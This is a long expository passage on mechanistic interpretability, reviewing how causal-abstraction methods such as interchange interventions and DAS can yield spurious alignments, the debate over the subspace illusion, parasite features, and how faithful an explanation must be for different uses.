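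On the hierarchical equality task, the IIA with rotations was, as before, much lower in the third layer than in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, it was close to 100 per cent in every layer. The earlier finding that the network keeps its two comparisons separate only in its early layers therefore depends on restricting the map to rotations.

In the best of five runs, the most powerful map also reached an IIA of over 80 per cent on a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50 per cent. As the network trained, simpler maps gradually reached an IIA as high as the most powerful map's.

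The results on language models were more extreme. The task was to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, as in the "Mary" and "John" example with GPT-2. The algorithm has one variable, which records which name is repeated, and it outputs the other name. The researchers tested four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learned the task, but with a non-linear map, all four had an IIA of 100 per cent before any training. The two smaller models had a lower IIA after training than before.

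The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map had a nearly perfect IIA throughout training, even before then. Maps with one or two layers reached 100 per cent only later, and rotations, which are simpler still, came close only in the fully trained model.

Some attempts failed. For the hierarchical equality algorithm that stores the identity of the first shape, even non-linear maps matched only about 50 per cent of swaps. When the researchers trained the map on only 1,000 swaps, it matched more than 99 per cent of them, but with 1.28 million it matched no more than 55 per cent. They conclude that the map was probably too small to fit that many. They also repeated the language experiment on five versions of the largest model, each trained from different random weights, and found no good alignment in one version that had learned the task.

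### Two algorithms and a known answer

A high score on an untrained network shows that the map can supply the answer itself. It is also important to know whether a powerful map can hide the difference between two algorithms in a network that works. For this, Sutter and colleagues used a task with three pairs of objects. Let A, B and C stand for "the first pair matches", "the second pair matches" and "the third pair matches". Two algorithms always give the same answer:

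- (A and B) or (B and C), with one variable for each bracket
- B and (A or C), with one variable for B and one for the bracket

They used interchange intervention training to make one network follow the first formula and another follow the second, so the correct explanation of each was known. Then they tested both algorithms on both networks. The table gives the approximate IIA in the second layer.

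| Network trained to follow | Algorithm tested | Rotation | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A and B) or (B and C) | (A and B) or (B and C) | 100% | 100% |
| (A and B) or (B and C) | B and (A or C) | 75% | nearly 100% |
| B and (A or C) | B and (A or C) | 100% | 100% |
| B and (A or C) | (A and B) or (B and C) | 65% | 100% |

With rotations, the right algorithm scores clearly higher than the others in both networks, but with non-linear maps the scores can't be used to identify it. This is more worrying than the results on untrained networks, because a researcher would notice that an untrained network can't do the task, whereas both of these networks are more than 99.9 per cent accurate. The comparison does favour rotations, since interchange intervention training put the variables in separate groups of neurons, where they are easy to find with a rotation.

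### The non-linear representation dilemma

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly. But if they put no limit on the map, they can get a perfect score for any algorithm, so the score is not evidence that the network implements that algorithm.

Some networks seem to store information non-linearly. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols encode each symbol in the direction of a vector and its position in the sequence in the vector's size, so no fixed set of directions holds the symbol at a given position. Other apparent examples are less of a problem for linear maps. For instance, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, but a circle lies in a plane, so researchers can isolate the plane with a rotation and swap both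 of its coordinates together. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. But most researchers have looked for variables with linear methods, which would tend to miss such cases.

Even a linear alignment map can have too much freedom. The network that adds all three digits at once has units for a + b, a + b + c and c, and its output copies the middle one. No rotation makes every swap of S succeed, but a linear map can, because it can also skew the coordinates. Suppose the new coordinates are the first unit, the second minus the first, and the third. On (1, 2, 3), all three equal 3. If an experimenter replaces the first coordinate with 9, its value on (4, 5, 6), and undoes the map, the middle unit becomes 9 + 3 = 12, as the algorithm predicts. Every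 other swap of S works too, because undoing the map performs the addition that the network was supposed to perform.

A natural compromise is to report the simplest map that reaches a given IIA. The results on Pythia support this, since simple maps worked only after the model had learned something. But there is no agreed way to weigh simplicity against accuracy. If a rotation gives an IIA of 85 per cent for one algorithm and a two-layer map gives 99 per cent for another, the theory does not determine which explanation is better.

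Researchers had the same argument about probes. A powerful probe can learn to compute a property that the network never computed, while a weak one can miss a property that is there. Proposed remedies included measuring how much a probe can memorise and penalising complicated probes, but according to Sutter and colleagues the debate was never resolved. Causal abstraction gained popularity with the promise of overcoming these limits, but they conclude that interventions still require assumptions about how networks store information. They suggest using linear maps when there is reason to think the variables are stored linearly, and otherwise weighing accuracy against complexity case by case. Their intuition favours linear maps for the sentence task, because the IIA under rotations followed the model's performance, but they say they can't justify this formally. The IIA under rotations was also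 sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a rotation may have learned part of the task.

### Triviality arguments in philosophy

Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 raised a version of this problem in well-known arguments against simple theories of computation. If a physical system runs a computation whenever its states can be paired with the computation's states, then almost any system runs almost every computation. Suppose a program goes through states A, B and A again, while a rock warming in the sun goes through three different temperatures. If we label the first and third temperatures A and the second B, the rock counts as running the program.

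The usual reply is that a computer must also behave correctly in situations that never arise. The rock's pairing covers only what happened, so it doesn't predict what the rock would have done from another starting state. David Chalmers added that a computation's states have parts, and that each part must correspond to a part of the physical system, with the same causal relations between them. Causal abstraction makes these demands precise by requiring separate parts for separate variables and checking what happens when someone changes them.

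The theorem shows that these demands aren't enough. Its map gives each variable its own coordinate and correctly predicts the result of every swap. Geiger and colleagues therefore treat it as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's and Searle's. The new argument is narrower in one respect, because it applies only to networks that already solve the task and keep their inputs distinct, while the argument about the rock has no such conditions.

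### Prediction as a test of explanations

Geiger and colleagues accept most of this argument. They define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps and agree that, if the class includes every map, every network that meets the premises implements every algorithm for its task. They are even willing to call this a suitable definition of implementation, because the map gives real control over the network. Anyone who has the map can look up which activations to set to get the result the algorithm predicts, and can change one variable without disturbing the others.

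But they deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation. They think it would be hard to ask for more than such a claim if the only goal were to control one fixed network on one fixed list of inputs. In practice, people usually want to predict how a network will behave on inputs they haven't tried, after further training, or on a task that nobody has fully specified, and an explanation should help them do that.

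They illustrate this with a child who can do the hierarchical equality task when one pair consists of shapes and the other of faces. If the child is following the usual algorithm, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails with arrows, the explanation was wrong or too broad. A network should likewise be able to apply the same algorithm to new inputs, but they expect this only if the alignment uses representations that are "native to how the system works". They cite work by Huang and others in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would behave on variations of a task, such as changing the currency in a question about whether a price lies between two numbers.

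They mention two ways to limit which maps are allowed, which are to accept only "natural" maps or to adopt an independent theory of what internal states represent. They point out that either would need support from something other than manipulation and control. They don't propose a fixed rule, and they expect the right restriction to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

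The table in the adding example shows why prediction is a sensible test. Its entry for (456, 123) was chosen to give 12, and it gives no information about how the network would add two-digit numbers. An experiment by Sutter and colleagues also supports using this test. In their main language experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When they tested with entirely different names, even complex maps failed on the untrained model, while the fully trained model still had a perfect IIA with a non-linear map and a fairly high one with a rotation. Testing with new names therefore exposed a spurious alignment but did not rule out non-linear maps in general.

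The reply still leaves two gaps. First, the new inputs have to differ in the right way. Most of the misleading scores in these experiments, including the 80 per cent on the untrained equality network, came from held-out swaps, so ordinary held-out data was not a strong enough test. Designing a better one took someone who suspected that the map relied on particular names. Second, Geiger and colleagues are partly reassured by how hard the maps were to find, noting that even reversible networks with several layers could not learn them. That is true for the algorithm that stores the first shape, but reversible networks did learn the maps for most of the other algorithms.

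The other gap is that passing the test doesn't single out one algorithm. In the task with three pairs, both formulas fit both networks on held-out data when the maps were non-linear. A harder test might separate them, but these experiments didn't include one. Prediction is therefore a good way to reject alignments in which the map does all the computation, but it hasn't yet been shown to identify the steps a working network takes. The reply to the theorem explains why a perfect score under an unrestricted map is such weak evidence, but it doesn't justify inferring a particular algorithm from a high IIA.

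### Several algorithms for one network

Restricting the maps doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either. Suppose a network's hidden layer stores a, b and c in three units, and its output adds them in a single step. An experimenter can rotate the hidden layer's coordinates so that one is proportional to a + b and another to a − b. Copying the first coordinate from the run on (4, 5, 9) into the run on (1, 2, 3) changes the units to 4, 5 and 3, and the output to 12. An algorithm that adds a and b first also outputs 12 on (1, 2, 3) when its intermediate sum is replaced with 9, the sum from (4, 5, 9).

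A different rotation isolates b + c. Copying that sum from the same source changes the units to 1, 6.5 and 7.5, and the output to 15, as predicted by the algorithm that starts by adding b and c. Every swap gives the predicted output for both algorithms. The same is true of a + c, of each digit alone and of the full sum, so seven algorithms have an IIA of 100 per cent in the same layer under the same class of maps. Pîslar and colleagues compared these seven algorithms on GPT-2.

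Sutter and colleagues credit Méloux, Maniu, Portet and Peyrard (2025) with showing that this problem is general. Several algorithms can align with the same network, and one algorithm can align with several parts of a network.

The seven results don't contradict each other, because each correctly predicts the effect of a different intervention. But no single result shows that the network adds a and b before it adds c. Testing several layers can help. If the network did add a and b first, some later layer should hold a + b in a form that can be swapped, but no longer hold a and b separately. In GPT-2, the seven algorithms scored differently from layer to layer, which made comparing them informative.

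Limiting the maps to rotations prevents the map from looking up the answer, which addresses the problem that the theorem poses but not this one. The seven algorithms fit because addition can be grouped in any order. Researchers can discover this only by scoring the rival algorithms, so a perfect IIA for one algorithm is weak evidence until they have tested the obvious alternatives in the same way.

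### When two explanations count as the same

If many algorithms fit a network, some of them may differ only in wording. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes that two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. On this view, researchers can ask whether two networks work the same way without first writing an algorithm for either.

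The paper's test, called congruity, makes variants of each network by changing parts outside the circuit for the task, which should leave the explanation the same. It then checks whether a network's activations are more like those of its own variant or those of the other network. Congruity ranges from 0, when the network's own variant is always closer, to 1, when each is closer half the time and the networks count as equivalent.

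The researchers tried this on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks that shared an algorithm. It averaged 0.43 across the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The measure therefore detected both the exact algorithm and the general approach, although all 600 networks were at least 96 per cent accurate.

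They also compared models on a task that requires choosing between two names. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models solve this task with different circuits. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. If this pattern holds for other tasks, a result about a small model would also apply to a larger one with high congruity, which could save a great deal of work.

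Congruity faces the same dilemma. It measures similarity by how well a linear function can turn one network's activations into the other's, so it could miss an algorithm that both networks share but store in different non-linear forms. The definition of equivalence also depends on which maps are permitted. If every map is allowed, the theorem implies that almost every network implements every algorithm for the task, so the definition can't distinguish between explanations.

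Mixing groups is a greater risk than non-linearity. Zaghw and colleagues show that re-coding values inside each group does not change which algorithms fit, even if the re-coding is non-linear. For instance, if a unit stored the cube of a + b, taking the cube root would change nothing. The map in the adding example, by contrast, mixes groups by putting information about all three digits into every coordinate.

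Some mixing is harmless for a particular algorithm. Zaghw and colleagues give an example with four binary variables in two groups, X1 with X2 and X3 with X4. The high-level model records only whether the two values in each group differ. A re-coding that flips both X1 and X2 whenever X3 is 1 mixes the groups, but it preserves this abstraction because flipping both values doesn't affect whether they differ. It would not preserve another abstraction built on the same groups, such as one that records X1 itself.

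These results apply once the groups are known. A researcher who has independent reasons to believe that certain directions belong together could use a non-linear map inside each group without making it easier for a wrong algorithm to pass. Finding the groups is harder. DAS also mixes neurons, so banning all mixing would rule out the most successful method for finding alignments.

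## High scores from unnatural or spurious interventions

An unrestricted alignment map can act as a lookup table for the algorithm's answers, and restricting the map to linear functions prevents this. But even under a linear map, a swap can produce the predicted output through a route that the network doesn't normally use, and IIA still counts the swap as a success.

### Two unrelated directions joined by a swap

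Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network whose output equals its input x. The input reaches the output by a direct route, which in their version is a third hidden unit. The network also has two other hidden units:

- u equals x, but nothing later in the network reads it.
- w is zero on every input, but the network adds 2w to its output.

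The output is therefore x + 2w, which is always x in practice. Unit u tells inputs apart but can't change the output. Unit w could change the output but is the same for every input. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swaps have these effects:

| Part swapped | u and w after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| u | 5 and 0 | 1 |
| w | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| both units | 5 and 0 | 1 |
| the diagonal between u and w | 3 and 2 | 5 |

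An experimenter swaps the diagonal by rotating the coordinates 45 degrees, so that one new coordinate is proportional to u + w and the other to w − u. The swap sets u + w to 5, its value on the source, and leaves w − u at −1, its value on the base. This gives u = 3 and w = 2, so the output is 1 + 4 = 5, the same as if the diagonal carried x.

The same thing happens for every pair of inputs. The claim that these two units carry x to the output therefore has an IIA of 100 per cent, even though swapping both units in full has no effect. The diagonal swap turns a difference in u into a change in w that no ordinary input causes.

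### The subspace illusion

Makelov and colleagues argue that language models provide many opportunities for this. Their argument concerns MLP layers, the parts of a language model that process the activations at each word separately:

1. Swapping a direction can work only if the direction differs between base and source and is able to change the output.
2. It can get these two properties from two unrelated directions, as the diagonal does.
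3. An MLP layer that sits between two communicating parts of a model is likely to contain both. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer computes 3,072 activations and compresses them into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on the rest of the model. A signal passing by the layer leaves traces in those dimensions, while other dimensions can imitate the signal.
4. A successful swap in such a layer therefore doesn't show that the layer carries the variable.

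They tested this on the task with "Mary" and "John", where the variable was whether the repeated name comes first or second in the sentence. Earlier work had traced this information from attention heads in layers 7 and 8 to heads in later layers, and had found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in that MLP and another in the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds its output to. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name and, in brackets, the share of answers it changed.

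| Part swapped | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% (0.0%) | 124% (54.8%) |
| The learned direction | 47% (4.2%) | 141% (74.8%) |
| The direction without its unread part | 14% (0.2%) | 128% (63.1%) |
| The unread part alone | 0% (0.0%) | 14% (0.4%) |

A value above 100 per cent means that the model came to rate the other name as more likely, on average. In the MLP, the unread part is what the compression discards. The model as a whole reads all of the residual stream, so there the researchers counted as unread only the part that three name-copying heads do not read.

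Removing the unread part of the MLP direction eliminated most of its effect, and swapping the whole layer slightly strengthened the correct answer. The direction in the residual stream passed both tests. It was also close to the direction that the name-copying heads are most sensitive to, with a similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

The most persuasive evidence for an illusion is that the researchers found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. If such a direction exists regardless of what the layer has learned, finding one is weak evidence of what it learned.

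### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Their main premise is that a network's inputs make its activations vary in many directions, which can include directions that later steps ignore. Even a direction that carries a variable will therefore usually have a component that later steps ignore. They conclude that relying on this component is a normal result of the network's geometry, so a test that penalises it will reject good explanations.

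They support this with the tiny network, treating the direct route as a third unit in the same layer. Both sides agree that this unit carries x. Wu and colleagues calculate that once its unread part is removed, a swap changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects the only direction that both sides accept.

That figure depends on whether what remains of the direction is rescaled. Its length is below one, and a swap along it normally requires rescaling it to a length of one. With rescaling, the output is 5 and the direction passes. Wu and colleagues mention that the original code rescales, but they say this would make the apparent illusion larger, when rescaling actually removes the illusion.

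This correction doesn't fix the test, however, because the diagonal then passes too. The test rejects the diagonal only if the direct route is outside the layer, as the residual stream is outside an MLP. The result therefore depends on where researchers draw the boundaries between a network's parts.

Wu and colleagues also point out that the tiny network has more than one correct description. Its term 2w equals (w + u) + (w − u), which is x − x. We can therefore describe the two units as doing nothing, or as carrying x twice with opposite signs. Under the second description, the diagonal swap reveals one of two signals that normally cancel.

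Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments, and consider an IIA of 4 per cent a failure to find anything, given that GPT-2 gets about 92 per cent of the sentences right. They add that the main score can be high even when no answer changes. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model's preference for that name has halved, but its answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had also made GPT-2 XL output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, using a direction learned from a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that this shows only that some direction can make the model produce the source's answer.

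The objection about the score is weaker for the "Mary" and "John" task. GPT-2 typically favours the correct name by about 33 to 1, and a 47 per cent reduction in the log odds lowers this to roughly 6 to 1. Several parts of the model contribute to the choice, and three with an effect of that size could together reverse it.

The two groups largely agree on the measurements. Wu and colleagues also got an IIA of about 4 per cent in the MLP and 70 per cent in the residual stream. They disagree about whether signals that cancel are real structure or an artefact of the method. Makelov and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely to be common, but they concede that nobody has a settled definition of the true explanation. The two groups also still disagreed about how often such directions mislead researchers in practice. Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, later became a co-author of the conference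 version of the original paper.

### Activations that the network never reaches

The diagonal swap produces a value of w that never occurs on ordinary inputs. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions often create such unfamiliar activations. For example, if the activations for all ordinary inputs fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. The paper proves that among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes avoids this problem entirely.

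They then tested three methods on language models from the Llama family: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping with Boundless DAS. All three moved activations farther from their usual distribution than sampling variation would explain. The problem therefore isn't confined to one method, but these results don't establish what share of individual swaps it affects or whether earlier conclusions were wrong.

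Unfamiliar activations can be harmless. A change has no effect on the output if it doesn't affect what the next layer computes. If later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, replacing 3 with 1 makes no difference, even if the new combination of coordinates never occurs naturally. But a change that leaves the output the same may still matter if the claim is about the intermediate steps.

Grant and colleagues describe a harmful case in a small network that assigns an input to class A if any of three units is active, and otherwise to class B. Ordinary class A inputs activate either the first or the second unit, and no ordinary input activates the third. When they add the average difference between the classes to two class B inputs, the network classifies both as class A, as predicted, but one of them only because the third unit switches on. The experiment therefore seems to confirm a theory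 about how the network recognises class A, even though the third unit plays no part in recognising ordinary class A inputs.

The change can also have effects that the test doesn't reveal. In an extended version of the network, the same altered activation still gives class A when another signal is below 0.75. When that signal is between 0.75 and 1, the network chooses a third class, which it wouldn't do for an ordinary input. A researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would miss this.

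To remedy this, Grant and colleagues train the alignment with a penalty that compares each swapped activation with the average of natural activations that have the intended values of the variables. In the tiny network, the penalty would compare the swapped values of 3 and 2 with the natural values of 5 and 0, and so discourage the diagonal.

A small penalty moved Boundless DAS's activations closer to normal on a seven-billion-parameter model without lowering its IIA. In a simulation with ten classes, training on the penalty alone reduced the distance from normal activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA was at least 99.7 per cent in both cases. The resulting alignments also worked better on classes left out of training. Across 30 training runs, IIA on these classes tended to be lower when the distance was larger, and distance accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in IIA. But the runs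 used different training objectives, so the larger distance may not have caused the lower IIA.

The penalty doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, and Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that hidden routes stay inactive. The penalty also requires natural examples with the right combination of values, which the researchers had to generate for the language model.

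### Parasite features

In the tiny network, nothing reads u and no ordinary input activates w. *Parasite Features* shows that neither condition is necessary. A linear map can also join two directions that the network does use, but for unrelated purposes. The paper calls the result a parasite feature, and proves that one exists under these conditions:

- One direction separates the inputs into two groups with a gap between them.
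- Another direction, not parallel to it, controls the output. Moving far enough one way gives one answer, and moving far enough the other way gives the other.
- Within each group, the inputs are close together along the separating direction, relative to the gap between the groups and the distance they would have to move to change the output.

For example, suppose one group lies between 1 and 1.2 along the separating direction and the other between −1.2 and −1. Along the controlling direction, every input lies within 0.5 of zero, and the output changes at 5 and −5. A linear map can triple a difference along the separating direction and add the result along the controlling direction. A swap between groups then moves the activation by at least 6 along the controlling direction, which is enough to change the output. A swap within a group moves it by at most 0.6, which leaves the output unchanged.

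A rotation can't amplify a difference like this, because it reads and writes along the same direction. The paper proves a similar theorem for rotations, but it requires the groups to be much farther apart. In this example, each would need to be more than 5.5 from the midpoint.

Both theorems also need a premise that the paper doesn't list, which is that the network already gives the algorithm's answers on ordinary inputs. When the base and the source are the same, a swap changes nothing, so the network's usual answer has to match the algorithm's. A researcher is also most likely to believe the algorithm when this premise holds.

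It doesn't hold for the paper's deliberately absurd test, in which a subject's gender controls the number of the verb. A sentence about a man next to a counter takes "is", and one about a woman takes "are". Every subject is singular, so a competent model should always prefer "is". The researchers used Pythia-1b, a small language model that handles both gender and number well. Their alignment map was a rotation followed by a linear stretch of only two coordinates, one of which they swapped.

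On new sentences, the swaps shifted probability strongly towards the verb that the absurd rule predicted. In Qwen2-1.5b, swaps at the best layer raised the odds of that verb about 17-fold with the more flexible map and 8-fold with a rotation alone. In GPT-2 medium, both methods raised the odds roughly 12-fold. Ordinary DAS, which uses only a rotation, can therefore also make an absurd rule appear to fit. These figures are changes in odds, so they don't show how often the models switched verbs.

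The other main test used a hypothesis that researchers had taken seriously, that a model adding two-digit numbers represents the carried 1. Suppose the base is 27 + 64, which requires a carry, and the source is 18 + 11, which doesn't. Swapping the carry should change the answer from 91 to 81. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, DAS had largely failed to find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B. With the extra stretch, swaps became highly accurate. Taken alone, this result would suggest that a slightly more flexible map had found the missing variable.

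Both tests used the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues had recommended searching there because everything the model computes at a given word passes through it, so no signal can bypass the swap. Searching there protects against their illusion, but a map can still join two directions that are both in the stream.

### Checks for spurious success

The researchers tested the carry result by trying hypotheses that can't be true. They trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by 1, by 2, and so on up to 9, and every version worked at least 96.6 per cent of the time. They also made the topic of a review, entertainment or food, control whether Llama-3.1-8B called the review positive or negative, although the adjectives should determine that. On average, swapping the topic made the predicted label about 37 times more likely relative to the other label. The map is evidently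 flexible enough to succeed without a genuine variable, so the high score for changing the answer by 10 is weak evidence that the carry is a genuine variable.

This doesn't prove that the network has no carry variable, since it could store one in another form. The failure of a nonsense hypothesis also doesn't prove that a sensible one is right, because the nonsense one may fail only because it lacks a suitable pair of directions. A nonsense hypothesis used as a control should therefore be about as easy to fit as the real one, and several controls are better than one.

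Plotting the network's outputs gives more direct evidence. The researchers moved activations to points throughout the learned two-dimensional plane and recorded how the answer changed. For the carry, ordinary problems lay in a middle region where the answer stayed the same. These problems were separated along one diagonal, while the answer changed by 10 along the other. In the genuine case of subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

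This check could give the wrong result if the prompts were poorly chosen. For example, if every feminine subject were also plural, feminine sentences would already lie in the plural region, and gender would appear to control the verb. Plots also become impractical when a variable occupies dozens of dimensions.

Removing the discovered subspace tests whether the network needs it. Llama-3.1-8B normally answers 99.1 per cent of the addition problems correctly. With the two dimensions found for the carry removed, it got 98.8 per cent right, compared with an average of 99.12 per cent after removing two random dimensions. A network that relied on those dimensions for every carry should have done much worse. But other parts of a network sometimes compensate for a missing one, so a small drop doesn't prove that the subspace is unused. A large drop wouldn't prove the hypothesis either, because the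 network may use the same directions for something else. The check is also useless for the gender task, because the model never performs that task.

Measuring the distance from normal activations can reveal swaps that push a network into unfamiliar states. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared altered activations with the natural variation at the same word. The altered activations were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long as the originals, within the usual range of 0.90 to 1.11. Their directions had a similarity to the originals above 0.99, but this alone doesn't show that they were normal, because the usual range starts at 0.997. The paper also found similar distances at a neighbouring word where the interventions had very different effects, which makes general disruption a less likely explanation of the effects.

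Measuring the distance between swapped and ordinary activations can miss parasite features, because the controlling direction may be active on ordinary inputs. A swap could then produce an activation that the network often reaches, but from other kinds of sentences. The overall distance can also be small when one rarely used direction has changed a lot, and a large distance may be harmless.

Even a swap between two normal activations can mislead if they are far apart. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, 2026) proves that the measured effect of a component includes its interactions with the rest of the network, and that these grow with the distance between the original and replacement activations. The interactions are negligible only if the network responds almost linearly between the two. In GPT-2's circuit for choosing between names, they made some components look more important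 than they were and hid others. Researchers therefore need to measure both how far a swap moves the activation and how unusual the result is.

Judging how reliable any of these checks is would be hard without swaps that are known to be spurious. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) creates some with minimal edits to a pretrained model. The edits add routes that have no effect on the test prompts, so the model's normal computation stays the same, but an intervention can activate them. Researchers can then score a check by whether it detects the interventions that succeed through an added route.

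## How much faithfulness different uses require

Even an algorithm that has passed every check for spurious swaps will usually mismatch the network somewhere. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers should ask whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful in practice rather than whether it is strictly faithful.

They had noticed that papers kept refuting explanation methods with counterexamples, and they expected this to continue. They reasoned that an explanation is an approximation that loses information, so it must differ from the model's computation on some inputs. But an explanation can lose information and still be exact, as the simple model of the petition vote is even though it leaves out who voted yes. Trained networks rarely allow such clean omissions, though, so the practical conclusion holds.

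Jacovi and Goldberg suggest grading faithfulness either by model and task or by region of the input space. They leave open how to set the bar. It depends on which interventions, which inputs and which errors matter for the use:

| Use | Interventions | Inputs | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a behaviour | swaps of the algorithm's variables, and changes to what it omits | those on which the behaviour occurs | a missing cause or a wrong step |
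| Predicting behaviour | any that help forecast outputs | the kind the network will meet next | wrong forecasts on unfamiliar inputs |
| Changing behaviour | the edit that someone will make | those on which they will make it | failed edits and side effects |
| Ruling out a behaviour | anything that could trigger it | every input the claim covers | a single failure |

For example, the algorithm that adds a and b first wrongly predicts Network C's output on every swap, because the network reads a + b as one less than it is. The algorithm still describes the order of the steps correctly, and subtracting one makes its predictions perfect. It matches Network B on 99 per cent of swaps, but because that network reads 18 as 0, the algorithm is no use to anyone who needs a guarantee about inputs that begin with two nines.

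Usefulness can't replace a direct test of faithfulness, however. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights would help users make better decisions because they look more sensible when the model is right, but they have nothing to do with how the model decides. The use determines how much faithfulness is enough, but researchers still have to measure it on the network. Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against using correct answers to grade explanations, since an explanation should cover a model's mistakes too. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark doesn't follow this advice, because it drops inputs that the model gets wrong.

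### Explaining with a slightly wrong model

Geiger and colleagues consider whether a less accurate algorithm can sometimes be the better explanation. Suppose a network follows the usual algorithm for hierarchical equality, except that it treats one pair of different shapes as matching. A longer algorithm that included this exception would describe the network exactly, but they tentatively offer several reasons to prefer the shorter one.

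First, the short algorithm lets us call the exception a mistake. If the exception is part of the algorithm, the network is doing what the algorithm prescribes, so we can't say it has misjudged the two shapes. Second, a larger system around the network might treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it, in which case the short algorithm describes the behavior the network is moving toward. Finally, generally choosing simpler algorithms may lead to better predictions.

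Philosophers of science call a deliberately false simplification an idealisation. For example, physics teachers ignore air resistance when they explain why a heavy ball and a light one land together. Including it would make the explanation more accurate but less clear.

One objection is that the omitted part may be the cause someone is looking for. Given 9, 9 and 3, Network B outputs 3 instead of 21. The simple algorithm explains how the network adds in general, but it leaves out the misreading that entirely explains this error. Total cholesterol obscured the cause of interest in the same way.

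An idealisation is acceptable if changing the omitted part would not affect the behaviour being explained. Researchers can test this by disturbing the unmapped variables, provided they use inputs where the behaviour occurs. Whether an algorithm's IIA is high enough depends on whether its failures involve that behaviour, so 70 per cent may be enough for one question and 99 per cent too low for another.

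### Predicting what a network will do on new inputs

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether a known algorithm helps to predict when a language model will be right. They used five tasks, mostly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For two of the tasks, earlier work had identified the algorithm clearly, and for the others only part of it. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

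1. Use DAS to find where the model stores a key variable of the algorithm.
2. Collect inputs that the model answers correctly.
3. Run the model on a new input, and copy the variable's activations into runs on several of the collected inputs.
4. Count how often the swaps give the output that the algorithm predicts. The more often they do, the more likely it is that the model's answer to the new input is right.

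The idea is that a model that has computed the variable properly is probably still following the algorithm. Huang and colleagues compared this method with the model's own confidence and with a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. They also changed the inputs in ten ways that shouldn't affect the correct answer, and chose changes that lowered the model's accuracy. The scores below give the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For confidence, the table shows the best of four variants.

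| Task and change | Model's accuracy, before and after | Confidence | Probe on the last word of the prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? New currency format | 96% to 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Choosing between two names. New language | 98% to 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts. New worked examples in the prompt | 90% to 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
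| Exam questions. Distracting text added | 65% to 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction about Harry Potter. Reworded prompt | 97% to 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation performed best in eight of the ten settings. The probe did better on ordinary price questions, scoring 0.96 against 0.91, but fell to 0.63 when the currency format changed. It had apparently relied on a feature that correlated with correct answers only on familiar inputs. The gain from counterfactual simulation was small on the exam questions, which range from law to algebra and share little except their multiple-choice format, so the algorithm covers only a small part of what the model does.

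IIA was a fairly good guide to which locations would predict correctness, but further increases stopped improving prediction as IIA approached 100 per cent, and some early locations with a high IIA predicted poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes those early variables easily whether or not its final answer is right. Prediction therefore depends on which variable the researcher has found as well as how well it fits.

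These results support only a narrow kind of prediction. The method needs the model's activations on the new input, so it can check an answer the model is producing but can't forecast behaviour on inputs nobody has run. It also predicts only whether the answer is wrong, not what the wrong answer will be.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tried the harder task of using a simplified version of a network in place of the original. They trained small transformers to close brackets of 20 types nested up to ten deep, then simplified how one layer chooses which earlier brackets to attend to. When they reduced that part of the calculation to four dimensions, the simplified version still gave the same answer as the original almost every time on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, it often disagreed with the original,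 which remained nearly perfect.

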